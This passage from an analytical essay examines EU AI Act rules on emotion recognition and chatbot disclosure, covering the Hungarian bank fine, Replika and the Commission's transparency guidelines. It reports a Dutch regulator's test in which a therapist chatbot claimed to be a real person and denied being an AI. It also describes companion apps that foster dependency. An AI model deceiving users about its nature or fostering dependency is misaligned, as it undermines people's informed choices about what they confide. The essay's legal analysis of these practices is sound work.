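The other reason is unequal power. An employee or pupil can rarely refuse to be monitored, and a wrong reading could affect their pay or grades. Recital 44 also warns that these systems could lead to discrimination and intrude on people's rights and freedoms. Of these, the European Commission singles out privacy, human dignity and freedom of thought. An accurate system would arguably intrude more than an inaccurate one, so this objection would still apply if the science improved. It also explains better than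 the scientific objection why the ban is limited to workplaces and education, since facial expressions are no more reliable as signs of emotion in a shop than in an office.

### Is the line in the right place?

The case against a wider ban is that emotion recognition can help people. The European Commission mentions detecting depression, preventing suicide and analysing emergency calls, and cites 2007 research on how the technology might assist people with autism. These uses depend on the same doubtful inferences. An autistic person who relies on software to interpret a colleague's face may be less able than others to notice its mistakes. But people who choose such a tool can stop using it, unlike employees whose managers monitor them with it. This is a reason to let people use emotion recognition for themselves, but it does little to justify a shop using it on its customers.

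The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a wider ban in their 2021 joint opinion on the Commission's original proposal. They wanted a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for uses such as health.

Policing is probably the strongest example in favour of a wider ban. Under the European Commission's draft, body cameras that assess from someone's posture and face whether they are about to fight are high-risk but not banned. Police may not have to inform the people they analyse, because Article 50(3) has an exception for law enforcement. If unequal power justifies a ban at work, it arguably justifies one in policing too.

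The exemption for text is easier to defend on scientific grounds than on privacy grounds. A statement such as "I have felt hopeless since March" is better evidence of a person's mood than their tone of voice, but it is also more intimate. Adding text to the definition could make nearly every chatbot high-risk, because any chatbot that responds appropriately to news of a death has in some sense inferred sadness. A more workable rule would restrict what companies do with the inference, such as keeping a profile of a user's moods or timing sales offers for when the user feels low.

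### The Hungarian bank

In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, fined Budapest Bank under the GDPR over software that analysed emotions. The fine was 250 million forints, or between about €634,000 and €676,000 in published conversions.

The bank recorded its customer service calls, and software analysed them for keywords and the speaker's emotional state. The software then ranked the calls to help the bank decide which customers to call back, as DLA Piper describes. The bank wanted to prevent complaints and keep customers, but it also used the results to rate its employees' work and make them more efficient, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

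The NAIH objected that the bank had not told customers it was analysing their calls partly to retain them. Customers therefore could not exercise their right to object, as Conformally explains. The authority also faulted the bank's reliance on legitimate interest. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that the authority found analysing the emotions in every incoming call disproportionate, given the risks to people's fundamental rights, and that a court later upheld the decision. The fine was Hungary's highest under the GDPR at the time, and CMS still lists it as the highest in an overview that covers the authority's 2025 annual report.

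The NAIH went further than the Garante did with Replika. The Garante faulted Luka for not identifying a legal basis in time, while the NAIH examined whether the emotional analysis itself was justified. The GDPR was also stricter here than the AI Act's ban would be. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits a bank from inferring its employees' emotions but not its customers' emotions, which were the main focus of the Hungarian case.

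### Enforcement so far

The emotion recognition ban and the fines for breaking it took effect on the same dates in 2025 as the manipulation ban and its fines. But according to a 2026 European Commission review, the rules on enforcing the bans apply only from 2 August 2026, and member states were still designating the responsible authorities at the time of the review. Those authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

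Denmark was among the first to act. In September 2026, its digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). By early December 2026, no fine under Article 5(1)(f) was publicly known.

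## Must a chatbot say that it is an AI, and does saying so protect people?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies without proof of harm, which the bans on manipulation require. It also covers companion chatbots that only exchange text, which fall outside the rules on emotion recognition.

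### What the duty requires

The duty falls on the provider, which for Replika is Luka. Luka is an American company, but the Act also binds foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists four conditions for the duty to apply. The system must use AI, its provider must have designed it for a genuine two-way exchange, it must communicate directly with someone, and that someone must be human. A support worker who uses AI to draft replies, but properly reviews and sends each one, therefore does not have to notify the customer.

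The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detail and name AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. The Commission put off formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to the covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By November, the Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. Like the Commission's guidelines on the bans, they are not binding.

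People must receive the information clearly, separately from other information, and no later than their first interaction with the system. The European Commission gives examples of what works and what does not:

| Setting | Adequate notice | Inadequate on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | An opening message or prominent banner stating that the user is dealing with an AI | A clause in the terms and conditions, or the word "assistant" |
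| Voice call | A spoken statement at the start | A distinctive tone |
| Website with several services | A notice attached to the chatbot itself | A general statement that the site uses AI |

In longer voice calls, the provider may also need to repeat the notice, for example after an interruption. If children are likely to use the system, the notice must be simple enough for them to understand, even if the provider did not aim the system at children. The same applies to elderly people and people with disabilities.

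A chatbot can still legally have a humanlike name, face or voice. These features cannot serve as notice that it is an AI, and they make it harder for a company to argue that no notice was needed.

Police and other authorities get an exception. A provider does not have to build in a notice if the law authorises the system's use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, so an undercover AI agent can operate without disclosing that it is an AI. The exception does not cover systems that let the public report crimes.

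The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as for any breach of Article 50. As with the bans, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible if the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine. Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach.

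### Is it obvious that Replika is an AI?

The other exception applies when it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. Replika seems likely to qualify. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation produced with a clinic at the French university Sciences Po, records that Luka advertises it as "your personal AI friend". Someone who downloads the app after seeing that description and then designs its avatar presumably knows they are talking to an AI.

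The European Commission reads the exception narrowly. It requires that users have almost no doubt they are dealing with an AI, and general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. It accepts the exception for a coding assistant available only to professional developers and for a computer-controlled character in a single-player game where no other human could take part, but not for a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. A provider must also consider everyone reasonably likely to use the system. If that includes vulnerable people for whom the AI would be less obvious, the provider cannot rely on the exception.

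This is arguably stricter than the Act, because the guidelines come close to using the least informed person as the standard instead of the average one. Luka could argue that it admits only adults, and its age checks seem to have improved. When BEUC's testers declared an age under 18, Replika blocked their email address, and clearing the browser data did not lift the block. But many adults are elderly or have disabilities, so relying on the exception would be risky for Luka.

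A company would gain almost nothing by leaving out the notice, since it can be one sentence. In BEUC's tests, Snapchat's chatbot My AI opened by introducing itself as "your AI chatbot". According to the European Commission, consumer law may also require a company that sells a subscription to an AI companion to tell customers that it is an AI before they sign up, even if that is obvious.

An opening notice would tell most Replika users something they already know. Reminders could make more of a difference. The European Commission considers a single notice enough in most cases, but it thinks periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier ones, such as AI companions, which users may become attached to or dependent on. It does not say how often these reminders should appear, but elsewhere in its guidelines it calls for a notice at least once at the start of an "interactive session",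 which could mean 365 notices a year instead of one for someone who opens the app every day.

The legal basis for reminders is weaker than the basis for the first notice. Article 50(5) requires notice no later than the first interaction and does not mention repeating it. A company fined for leaving out reminders could argue that the Commission had added a duty the legislators never wrote. The authority could reply that Article 50(1) requires that people be aware they are dealing with an AI, and that someone months into a relationship with a chatbot may forget this.

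Even with a daily notice, a company would only have to tell users that the chatbot is artificial, not that it may have no feelings for them or that the company may earn more if they keep talking. Luka's slogan, "the AI companion who cares", shows how little the duty affects emotional claims, because it discloses that the companion is an AI while promising that it cares.

BEUC argues that companies may be engaging in a misleading commercial practice under consumer law when they advertise a chatbot as having a mind or the capacity to understand. One of its examples is Character.AI's former slogan, "AI that feels alive". BEUC's objection is to what the company claims the AI can do, so a notice that the product is an AI would not resolve it.

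### The therapist that claimed to be real

Some chatbots have denied being AI. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested nine chatbot apps for friendship or mental health and published the results in its *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (February 2025). It did not name the apps, but they were among the most popular in the app stores, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025). The authority checked whether the chatbots were transparent and consistent, how they responded to mental health problems, and what they did in a crisis.

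In one conversation from October 2024, a tester asked a therapist character in a companion app whether it was a person, and it replied that it was a "100% real live person". When the tester asked directly whether it was an AI chatbot, the character denied it and asked why the tester would think so.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this generation of apps was generally not transparent or reliable enough, and risky in a crisis. Its summary does not include how many of the nine apps admitted to being AI, so the therapist example shows that such denials happen but not how common they are. DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025) reports more loosely that the apps did not always make clear that users were chatting with an AI.

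The disclosure duty did not yet apply at the time. In August 2025, the Dutch government responded to the findings by pointing to the transparency rules due a year later (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). It gave the example that AI-generated content would have to carry a mark. But that is a separate duty under Article 50(2), which requires marks that software can read, and such a mark would not help a user who has just asked a therapist chatbot whether it is real.

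According to the European Commission, Article 50(1) requires a provider to make sure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. A notice at sign-up would therefore not excuse the therapist's false answer. An authority could also call the answer a deceptive technique under Article 5, but it would then have to show significant harm, which Article 50(1) does not require.

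Role-play complicates this, because a user may have created the character and want it to stay in role, and a language model told to play a human therapist will tend to answer as one. The guidelines make no exception for role-play when they discuss questions about a chatbot's nature. A permanent "AI" label above the chat would help, because nothing the model writes can remove it, but the user would still have received a false answer to a sincere question. To be safe, a provider would have to make the model drop the role when a user asks whether it is an AI. That seems a small interruption for users enjoying the fiction, since they can resume it afterwards.

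### Does knowing protect people?

The legislators expected disclosure to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and adjust how much they trust it. This is most plausible for people who never chose to talk to an AI. bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (2025) reports that in October 2025 two Dutch regulators were concerned that companies' contact pages increasingly lead straight to a chatbot, and that customers often get worse or inaccurate answers. A customer who knows the answer came from a chatbot can check it or insist on speaking to a person.

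Most users of companion chatbots already know that they are talking to an AI. In a 2025 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, cited by BEUC, nearly one in five teenagers reported that they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 42% reported the same of friendships. Because the question was about AI, the teenagers knew that the relationships they were reporting were with an AI. The results therefore suggest that people can be attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. They do not show whether people would be more attached if they did not know, and they overstate how many of the teenagers had such relationships themselves, because the figures include people they knew.

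BEUC's own test of Replika supports the same conclusion. Over six weeks, researchers posing as "Mark", a man looking for something like a girlfriend, held conversations of about 30 minutes with the app. When Mark asked Replika to be his girlfriend, it accepted and told him "There's definitely a connection between us". It was open throughout about being an AI. BEUC concluded that Replika had strong safeguards, for example against sexual content involving minors, but still fostered dependency. A researcher playing a part cannot become dependent, so the test is evidence of what the app offers, not of its effect on users.

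Trust and attachment may well respond differently to disclosure. Someone who learns that their therapist is a chatbot has good reason to double-check its advice about medication, but less reason to stop enjoying the conversation. BEUC describes users who may know they are being deceived but are too caught up in the deception to resist. If that is right, more information would not help them much.

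There is even less evidence for reminders. The European Commission recommends them without citing any experiments, and acknowledges that people may stop noticing reminders they see too often. The experiments on manipulative farewells did not test reminders. The Dutch authority had called for more research on chatbots used for therapeutic support, but the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties replied that none was then under way specifically on that use in mental health care. A convincing test would randomly assign regular users of a companion chatbot to see reminders or not, and track their loneliness and time on the app for several months.

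### Reminders and lonely users

Reminders might also hurt people. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot because they have nobody else could take "I am not human" to mean "you are alone". The timing could make this worse, because the European Commission wants reminders when users express emotional distress, among other situations. A person who has just typed that nobody would miss them might close the app after the reminder and still have nobody else to talk to.

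This is a serious objection to unrequested reminders, but a much weaker one to a notice at the start, before the user has formed any attachment. It is also a weak objection to answering a direct question honestly. Someone who asks whether their therapist is real wants to know, and may look for treatment elsewhere depending on the answer.

Disclosure can be defended as a minimum right even if it does not reduce attachment, because people decide what to confide, and how seriously to take affection, partly according to who or what they are dealing with. A company that hides that its chatbot is an AI takes that decision away from them, even if the conversations do them good. In the same way, a fake doctor wrongs a patient even if the patient feels better afterwards. The European Commission likewise connects transparency with personal autonomy and human dignity, as well as with preventing fraud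 and misinformation.

This argument supports the first notice, and an honest answer when a user asks, more than it supports reminders. An adult who knows that Replika is an AI does not lose a right if the app doesn't repeat it, so reminders have to be justified by their effects. Repetition is easier to justify for children, who may not have understood the first notice. The European Commission recommends giving children the information gradually so that they remember it.

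For adults, providers could avoid much of the potential harm through design. The guidelines allow a permanent label near the text box, which stays visible without interrupting the user. In a crisis, the chatbot could give a helpline number along with the reminder that it is an AI. The apps in the Dutch test rarely referred people in crisis to professional help, and a referral would probably help a desperate user more than any wording of the notice.
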